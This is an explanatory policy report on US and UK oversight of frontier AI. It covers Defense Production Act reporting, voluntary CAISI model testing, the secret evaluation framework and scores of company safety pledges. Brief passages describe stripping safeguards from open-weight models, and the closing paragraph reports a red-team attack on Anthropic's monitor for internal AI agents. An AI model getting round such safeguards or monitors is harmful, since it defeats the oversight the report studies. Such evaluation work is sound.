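Very little is public about what happened in the year between the first demands and the revocation. Boak's article names no company that reported, the Commerce Department does not appear to have published a list of respondents, and no refusal or prosecution is publicly known. This does not show that everyone complied, because section 705 lets a company ask for confidential treatment. Officials may not then disclose its information unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defense. An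 official who willfully breaks that rule faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that willfully refuses to report.

The duty may also have applied to very few companies. By public estimates, no model released before January 2024 had used 10^26 operations in training, so the earliest reports probably concerned planned models and perhaps computing clusters. A company with no such plans and no cluster of the required size had no report to withhold. Outsiders can therefore infer almost nothing from the lack of known refusals about how a reluctant company would have behaved, or whether the Justice Department would have taken it to court.

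### Whether the power is still in force

The revocation ended Biden's instructions to the Secretary but did not change the Defense Production Act. Section 705 of the Act is still in force as of December 5, 2026, although no current order uses it to require reports on AI models.

Most of the act is temporary, and lately Congress has renewed it for short periods:

- The act lapsed in October 2025. It was at least the second lapse in 40 years, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an advocacy group that counts at least 53 renewals since 1950.
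- In November 2025 Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, as Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records.
- In December 2025 the annual defense policy act extended it to September 30, 2026.
- A stopgap funding law then moved the date to December 11, 2026. The one-sentence extension is section 2004 in the Congressional Record (2026), and the president signed the law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

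Another extension is likely but not certain. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward a package that would combine a new stopgap funding bill with the defense policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Congress has used both kinds of bill to extend the act in the past year. The extension may be short again, since the administration has reportedly suggested funding agencies through March 31 and some Democrats prefer February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A House bill would renew the act until September 30, 2031. A committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

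If the act lapses, the status of section 705 will be open to argument. The U.S. Code gives the president the information power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which would extend it to December 2028. But a note to the same section refers readers to the act's general expiry clause, and section 705 is not among the four provisions that the Congressional Research Service lists as exempt from that clause. The government probably has the better argument, because the two-year phrase would mean nothing if the power expired with the rest of the act. A company that wanted to delay could still argue in court that the power had expired. It would be less likely to escape punishment for an earlier refusal, because section 706 preserves prosecutions for offenses committed before the expiry date.

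### Drafting, authority and durability

The weaknesses of section 4.2 call for different remedies, and its drafting was the easiest to repair. Biden's lawyers could have cited section 705 and its penalties, told the Secretary to use a regulation or a written demand, and named an official to refer refusals to the Attorney General. They could also have tried to require a minimum set of tests, although that would have stretched a power to collect information even further. The September 2024 proposal dealt with some of these points, and the administration needed no new law to make it.

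If a court had held that the Defense Production Act does not cover safety results, a clearer order would also have failed, because only Congress could have granted the missing authority. Nobody is known to have challenged the order in court on this ground, so its authority remained doubtful but was never ruled insufficient. Changing the $10,000 limit on the fine would also have required Congress to act.

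The reporting duty ended because it depended on an executive order, which Trump could revoke without showing that section 4.2 was badly written or unlawful. A larger penalty would have stopped applying the same day. A final regulation would normally have been harder to undo, but if it had been completed in the last months of 2024, the new Congress could have canceled it under the Congressional Review Act by simple majorities in both houses, with Trump's signature. A statute specifically requiring the reports would have protected the duty better.

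## Getting a model tested when the developer may refuse

Federal evaluators regularly examine American models before release, with the developers' consent. A developer can limit a voluntary test in many ways without refusing it outright. For example, it can offer a different model, keep the safeguards switched on, deliver the model late or restrict what the evaluators may tell others. Outsiders can detect only some of these limits.

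### Signing the agreement

The testing center signed its first two agreements in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

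A memorandum of understanding usually records the parties' intentions, and neither side can normally sue over it. NIST published a summary of the two documents but not their text, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies promised to provide every major model or only agreed on how access would work when they chose to offer one.

On May 5, 2026 the center, by then called CAISI, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's AI action plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* says the earlier partnerships were with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not list the changed clauses, but it said that the agreements allow testing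 in classified environments, that evaluators from other agencies may take part, and that the drafters left room to respond quickly to advances in AI.

A company that never signs is fairly easy to spot. Neither announcement names Meta or Amazon, for instance, though they may still have been in talks. It would be harder to notice if a company signed and later stopped cooperating, because nothing public requires it or the center to announce the change. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that, that same month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on the three new agreements without explanation. The removal does not cancel the agreements, but it makes it harder for the public to ask whether the companies are honoring them.

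### Choosing the model and the moment

The 2024 summary refers to "major new models" without defining "major". The developer can therefore decide that a specialized version, a modest update or a system for its own staff does not qualify. It also knows what it is training before evaluators do, and they cannot ask to test a model they have not heard of.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released. If all of them took place under the agreements, that is about two a month since August 2024. NIST did not break the total down by company or separate tests done before release from those done after. The total also counts a two-day check the same as a two-month study. NIST did not say how many models the companies released or finished training in the same period, so the share of models that CAISI missed can't be worked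 out from the total.

Companies supply some of the evidence. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google said on July 21, 2026 that the government had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and that officials had worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on July 9. A company has much more reason to publicize this kind of cooperation than to mention a model it kept from the government. A reader can compare a company's releases with its statements about government testing and ask about any major release those statements don't cover. This method doesn't work for models the company never releases.

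Developers can limit testing time just as easily. NIST has published no minimum testing period for its agreements, and the 30 days in Trump's June order are a maximum. In a few days, evaluators can run automated question sets, but they need longer to build tools around a model, try many attacks and work out whether a failure comes from the model or their own setup. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and cautioned that their testing time was limited. The public sees such a caution only if the evaluators publish a report.

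### How deep the access goes

Two kinds of safeguard can hide a model's capabilities from an evaluator. System-level safeguards are separate programs around the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous questions or answers. Model-level safeguards are refusals the model learned in training. A developer can switch off system-level safeguards for a chosen customer, but it has to supply a different version of the model to remove the learned refusals.

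| Access | What evaluators can do | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts as any customer would | Abilities that either kind of safeguard hides |
| Interface with system-level safeguards off | Measure more of what the model can do | Abilities hidden by learned refusals |
| Interface to a version without learned refusals | Come close to the model's full ability | What an attacker could add by further training |
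| Model weights | Run, retrain and inspect the model privately | The training data and the developer's own records |

In the first three rows, the model normally stays on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. The operator may be able to see the evaluators' prompts and can end access at any time.

NIST says developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, so in some cases they may not, and "reduced" can cover a wide range. The clearest public example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares a Chinese model with American ones. CAISI used Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through cloud interfaces. For the capability tests, it used versions with system-level safeguards disabled that were not available to the public. Learned refusals stayed active in every model, so this was the access described in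 the table's second row. CAISI may have had deeper access in tests it did not publish.

A model that refuses to write an attack program scores as badly on that task as one that does not know how. Evaluators can count refusals and warn that the score is a minimum, but they cannot tell from the transcript what the model could have done. For the part of the assessment that measured safeguards, CAISI switched the American models' protections back on, because it wanted to see what an ordinary user would encounter. If a report gives one score without describing the configuration, readers cannot tell whether the evaluators measured the model's ability or its safeguards.

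A developer might also supply an earlier or weaker version than the one it plans to sell. Evaluators who keep their access after release have a reasonable defense, because they can repeat the same tests on the public version and look for a jump in capability. The 2024 and 2026 agreements both provide for testing after release, but it is not publicly known whether CAISI routinely makes this comparison.

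### Open-weight models and the test nobody can refuse

Z.ai had made the weights of GLM-5.2 public, so CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and tested the model on its own cloud servers. Because CAISI did not use Z.ai's interface, Z.ai could not close an account, watch the prompts or insist on a secrecy agreement. CAISI first checked its setup by reproducing the scores that Z.ai had reported on two public tests.

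The assessment also shows that independent testers can rate a model lower than its developer does. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested it on PortBench, in which a model must rebuild a software tool in another programming language. CAISI had written the test itself and kept it private so that developers could not train on it. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI concluded that the Chinese model was significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. The gap was smaller on a well-known public coding test, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%.

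CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component. It added that anyone who runs an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards. An attacker might strip out the refusals, but CAISI chose not to test a version altered in this way, so its results are a minimum estimate of the model's potential for misuse.

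A large drawback of this kind of testing is that it starts after release. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so evaluators who find a danger can warn users and defenders but cannot prevent the release. When an American company plans to publish weights, a test could change the outcome only in the weeks before release, when evaluators need the company's permission, as they would with any other developer.

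### What the law protects when a company shares

A developer that lets evaluators test an unreleased model gives them information that rivals, hackers and opposing lawyers would want. Federal law protects some of this information. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A criminal statute also punishes federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorization.

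These laws only partly protect the confidentiality of test results. An agency cannot waive its duties under the Freedom of Information Act, so even if it promises secrecy in a testing agreement, it can withhold results from a requester only where an exemption applies, and courts have the final say on that. Congress can demand documents, and people who sue a company can seek the company's copies of the findings. The confidentiality rule in section 705 of the Defense Production Act covers information that the government obtains under that section, so it does not cover the results of a purely voluntary test. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of hacking threats, but a measurement of how well a company's own model can hack does not obviously fit the law's definitions. Congress also let that law lapse for several weeks in the fall of 2025.

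The government can also act on what it learns even if that information is kept from the public. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available. Whatever prompted that decision, another developer could reasonably conclude that showing officials a dangerous ability may delay a product.

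It is hard to judge how much these gaps deter companies. Five developers signed agreements despite them, so the gaps probably limit the depth of cooperation more than they prevent it. A cautious lawyer might approve a test on the company's servers but not a transfer of weights, or a spoken briefing but not a written report. Incident reports raise similar doubts. Trump's task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which mentions no statute requiring them to do so. A company that complied would want to know who could later read its report and use it in court.

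### The halt to public reports

Evaluators who finish a test can report the results to the developer, other agencies or the public. Feedback to the developer may lead to fixes, and the May agreements were meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements". But the developer can accept the findings and change nothing, and outsiders would notice only if the findings were published.

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, linked the instruction to a dispute over who should assess powerful models and how to weigh innovation against national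 security.

The security argument has some force. From a detailed report on an unreleased model, foreign governments could learn how far American developers have got, and criminals could learn which system to try first. The report could also reveal what evaluators can detect. But these risks are a better reason for removing details or delaying a report than for publishing nothing. As ABC News pointed out, federal researchers crash-test cars and share the data with the public.

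Objections came from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on June 26. His letter (Budd, 2026) opens with the reported order to stop publishing. His office argued in a press release (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that CAISI's research helps American developers and strengthens the country's ability to evaluate models. Budd raised the matter more than a month before August, the date ABC News gives for Congress's questions.

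Then, on July 17, the center published its GLM-5.2 findings in a full assessment and a short summary, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). So the halt was either narrower than the first accounts suggested or open to exceptions. The assessment even includes scores for the three American models it used as a comparison. Officials may have been distinguishing between a model that anyone can download and one that a company has shown them in confidence. That distinction would be defensible, since a report on GLM-5.2 gives attackers little they could not find out themselves. But the administration has not publicly explained it, and the White House did not answer ABC News's specific questions about the center.

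Some subjects seem to have disappeared from the center's assessments. On August 13 Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick why the center had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In the same letter, Khanna (2026) also asked about the lack of a permanent director. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) connects the omission to the center's latest assessments. The GLM-5.2 assessment supports the complaint. It covers general capability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on propaganda or censorship.

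ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. This appears accurate for model assessments. In late November, the news item on the center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, was still the GLM-5.2 assessment from July. But the report was slightly too broad, since the center had put its name to the October guidance on AI incidents.

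The halt has also made refusals harder to detect. When the center was free to publish, a missing report on a major American model was at least a reason to ask whether the company had cooperated. Now a report may be missing because the company declined, because the center never asked, or because officials are withholding the results.

### A framework that only participants can read

The voluntary framework under the June order, which gives agencies a way to see models with advanced hacking abilities early, was supposed to make these arrangements more orderly. A White House official said agencies had completed it by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework should settle which "trusted partners" get a model early and how officials protect a model in their hands,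 covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

The order classifies the capability threshold but not the framework. The official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

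Forlini reported that White House staff went through the framework on August 4 with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of smaller companies. Attending the briefing did not commit a company to anything, and the administration has not published a list of those that later agreed to take part. The closest available substitute is this partial list of the companies briefed. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If it did, companies already working with CAISI would have had little to change. A company outside the briefing had to decide whether to opt in without having read the terms.

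That difference could have commercial consequences. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described critics' fear that officials were quietly deciding who gets a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely missing from the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the text published. Leaving out open-source developers is also odd for security reasons, because nobody can withdraw their models after release.

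The framework covers less than the center's agreements do. Its tests measure hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A model that could help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might fall outside the framework, and evaluators would have to rely on the center's separate agreements to get access to it.

Members of Congress had trouble finding out more. MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026) describes a letter in which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and other Democrats asked the administration to explain how it assesses frontier models and its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models". The letter, dated August 3 (U.S. Senate, 2026), is addressed to six officials at the State, Treasury and Commerce Departments and the White House, apparently because the senators could not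 assume that any one official was in charge.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for records on the framework, Hale (2026) reported on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A week later the text was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found nearly everything of substance blacked out, as described in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages did show that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

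The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later told Protect Democracy in writing that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That refusal, which came by early November, is the latest known development in the case. It may reassure companies that worry about leaks through records requests, but it also keeps the framework's terms secret four months after its completion.

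The Cato Institute (2026) objected in August that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria evaluators use or who the trusted partners are. Without those facts, outsiders cannot distinguish a company that refuses a test from one whose model fell below the classified threshold. Officials could do so only if they already knew enough about the model to apply the threshold.

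### Britain's institute and a second permission

Britain's testing body has also depended on companies' consent from the start. Developers and governments agreed on testing at the British AI summit in November 2023, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet let the institute test their models before release. The companies had publicly agreed to testing without settling which models they would share, when, or how much access they would give. The August 2024 agreements in the United States at least created a way to arrange testing, and both countries' institutes used it for joint tests later that year.

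In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, before release. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason for reviewing them in the United States first: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British testers.

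This was a request, like most of what the US government has put to developers, and no public report identifies a law requiring companies to comply. It still put the companies in an awkward position, because sharing a model with the British meant going against their own government's wishes.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had dropped the request, so American developers can again give Britain early access without displeasing the White House, though they can still decline. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the change, according to the Straits Times. None of them has published terms that would prevent a similar request before the next release.

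## Checking whether companies kept their promises

The 2023 commitments did not assign anyone to check compliance, and the government publishes little about what companies let it test. Researchers and nonprofit groups have tried to measure compliance, mostly by reading what the companies publish. Their scores are the best public record of how voluntary pledges have worked, but they depend heavily on how the scorers word each test and how they treat companies that have published nothing.

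### Turning a promise into a score

A scorer first splits each promise into indicators, which are questions the scorer can answer with evidence. The scorer then collects public documents, decides whether they satisfy each indicator, and adds up the points.

The scorer also needs a rule for indicators with no public evidence, because a company may have kept a promise without telling anyone. If missing evidence counts as failure, the total measures publicly proven compliance, which can be much lower than actual compliance. If the scorer drops those indicators, a secretive company can score well on the few facts it chose to release. Reporting the unknowns separately is more informative. Suppose a company has clearly met 15 of 30 indicators and clearly failed three, with no evidence on the other 12. Its true compliance is somewhere between 50% and 90%, a range that a single score would hide.

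In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a company zero for any promise it said nothing about. Two of the promises they scored show how much a promise's wording matters.

In the vaguer commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Outsiders cannot observe empowerment, so the researchers checked whether a company identifies such a team and whether its documents show that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed, partly because their pre-launch process includes trust and safety assessments. Anthropic failed because the researchers found no evidence about a trust and safety team specifically, but it does describe safety work as a company-wide goal, and another scorer could reasonably have passed it.

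The promise on bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws, is more precise. Adobe got credit for extending its existing bounty program to Firefly, its image generator. Salesforce also has a bounty program but got no credit because it doesn't say the program covers its AI systems. Two people reading the same pages would probably agree on both decisions.

The scoring affects the result even here. Under the White House text, a company can either set up bounties or prizes for its AI systems or add those systems to an existing program. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company that kept its promise by doing just one got half marks. Their average for this commitment is 34%. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies, or 50%, kept the promise.

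### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

The study covers all 16 companies that signed, 15 in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used only material that the companies had deliberately published by December 31, 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team then discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each. Since the two researchers would have agreed on roughly half by chance, applying the rubric took a good deal of judgment.

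The average score was 53% and the median 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Average | Detail behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies without such models got full marks |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 described capabilities; five reported safety evaluations |
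| Research on societal risks | 55% | Two showed that they empower trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; two shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Two covered every risk the text lists |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it helps citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight scored zero |
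| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven scored zero |

The study gives two different figures for weight security. The difference matches the score of one company, Palantir, which gets zero in the text but full marks in a chart. Weight security is the weakest area by either figure.

Scores in the strongest area are inflated. Anthropic, for example, made no audio or image models and received all four points for marking their output by default. Without those indicators, Anthropic's total would fall from 80% to 77%. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%, so the commitment would have ranked first anyway. The scoring was also lenient because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although the encryption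 on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A zero for weight security is poor evidence of a broken promise, because the companies promised to protect their weights, not to describe the protections. Describing them might help a thief. Some disclosure still seems possible, since at least one company documented each of the three practices the study looked for.

A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise under the commitment on public reports than under the others, because here the companies promised to publish. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had reported safety evaluations of their leading models. Amazon described its red-teaming but left out the results, which it had promised to report. Some of the other eleven companies may be able to argue that the commitment didn't apply, because it covers only models more powerful than a stated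 comparison. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, and some of those models might not have been powerful enough to be covered.

The evidence also ends three weeks before Trump took office, so the study cannot show whether companies kept these promises after the administration that had asked for them left office. Nobody appears to have repeated the study since.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

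Sixteen companies made another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Later signatories brought the total to 20 by February 7, 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page.

Each company's main promise, to publish a safety framework by the next summit, is unusually easy to check. That summit opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. A framework sets out which risks the company considers intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest clause, in which signatories agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below their thresholds.

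Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul summit began. Magic, a coding start-up, and the South Korean company Naver published theirs later in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, published theirs in the ten days before the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft by then. It promised a revised version within three months but didn't publish one until August 2025.

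By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker run by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve frameworks, including those of Cohere and Nvidia. Six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The tracker listed IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarized its existing practices and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices.

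The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and found that ten of the original 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Meta was among the ten, although it had published a framework on time. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Claims that most companies complied and claims that most failed may both be accurate for the same month, depending on the test used.

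The companies that missed the deadline have been slow to publish their frameworks. In December 2025, METR still listed the same six companies without one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counted eight of 20 companies without one that November, which matches METR's six plus IBM and Samsung. The latest check is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 3, 2026. It covers only two of the six, Mistral and Z.ai, and neither had published a framework by then, almost 16 months after the deadline.

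Mistral may have an unpublished framework. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give such a document to the EU's AI Office. If Mistral has done so, it may be managing its risks better than the trackers suggest. It would still have missed the Seoul deadline, because it promised to publish the framework.

A published framework can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from steps that at least one competitor has already promised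 to take.

These percentages measure what the documents promise, not whether companies follow them. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording often makes compliance hard to judge. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a major step, such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate". Under such wording, a company that considers a pause but continues development has still followed its framework.

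### Late and missing reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a short document on the model's abilities and limits, about three weeks later. Google defended the delay by saying the first release was experimental. The 2023 commitments make no exception for experimental releases, but they set no deadline for a report. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments over the same release, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

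OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and said none was needed because the model was not at the frontier. That explanation fits the scope clause in the voluntary commitments OpenAI signed in July 2023, although GPT-4.1 was a major product for software developers.

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, described it as the most intelligent model in the world and published a model card about six weeks later. A company that makes such a claim can hardly argue that its model is too weak to need a report. But xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments, so critics had to rely on the more general promises of transparency in the Seoul text.

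Some newer gaps are harder to classify as broken promises. Meta's current framework commits the company to publishing a specification of how it intends its frontier models to behave. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no such specification for Muse Spark, the Meta model it assessed. The framework sets no deadline, so outsiders cannot tell whether the document is late.

Companies also make claims that outsiders cannot test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had "successfully shared" such information, but did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident were involved. The members may be keeping this promise in full, but the announcement would also be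 accurate if two companies had exchanged a single report.

### Companies that rewrote their policies

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached stated danger thresholds. Its reviewers focused most on Anthropic, which had replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do.

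Anthropic made that change in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful rivals kept going. OpenAI had added a related provision in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own protections stricter than the competitor's.

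The companies' argument has some merit, because a pause by one developer would not stop the others. But if every developer's safeguards depend on its rivals' safeguards, one company's decision to loosen them gives the rest a reason to follow, which is the kind of race to the bottom the reviewers feared. The timing matters most to someone deciding how far to rely on a pledge, because the four companies relaxed the promise as their models became more capable, when it would have become hard to keep.

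It is less clear whether the changes broke the Seoul commitments. The clause against developing or deploying a model with unacceptable risks has no exception for competition. However, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI governance documents, records another clause that lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI can point to published explanations. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had made some earlier revisions without a clear justification, and those are harder to defend under the same clause.

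Frequent revisions also make checking difficult, because anyone assessing a decision needs the version of the policy that was in force when the company made it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Checking is still possible if a company keeps its old versions public, as Anthropic does.

### What the independent indexes measure

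The *AI Safety Index* is the broadest current comparison of company practices. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and gave it to seven outside experts, who graded each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66, where an A is 4.0, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

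The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of the experts share the institute's concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. These objections apply more to the letter grades than to the underlying facts, so a reader who distrusts the panel can still use the evidence sheets to check, for instance, whether a company has published a framework.

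The institute also lacked information from some companies, because only five of the nine replied to its survey. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not reply, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing information may explain part of that fall, but the reviewers also criticized xAI's safety testing and the use of its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of minors. When companies did reply, the institute had to assume their official statements were true.

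The other major index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how open they are about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. That drop overstates the change in behavior, because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added less open companies. But most of the companies scored in both years also scored lower in 2025, with declines of two points for Amazon, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Companies also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

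More open companies do not always plan better for safety, so a ranking is useful only to readers who know which of the two it measures. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, the highest score in the index's history, but METR does not count it among the companies with a framework for severe risks. Anthropic leads the safety index but scored far lower than IBM on transparency.

### Secrecy, breach and what companies would have done anyway

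The 2024 edition of the transparency index provides direct evidence that some low scores reflect secrecy. The researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. Fourteen did, and on average they released new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. A scorer working only from earlier documents would have treated much of that information as missing. A company that scores zero because it has disclosed nothing may therefore score higher when researchers ask it for information. This does not show that companies were secretly keeping their safety promises, since many of the new facts concerned matters such as training hardware and data labor.

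If a company doesn't disclose what it has done, someone needs access to its internal practices to tell whether it has broken a promise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outside reviewers check whether a company follows its own framework, and notes that Anthropic and G42 have committed to such reviews. A reviewer could inspect a company's controls on model weights and report whether they meet its promise without describing them publicly. That would resolve most of the doubt about weight security, the lowest-scoring commitment of 2023.

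METR has shown that companies can allow this kind of access. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and in March 2026 METR reported several new vulnerabilities. Reading public documents would not have revealed them. The exercise tested how well a safeguard worked, but a compliance review would also have to compare the company's conduct with each of its promises.

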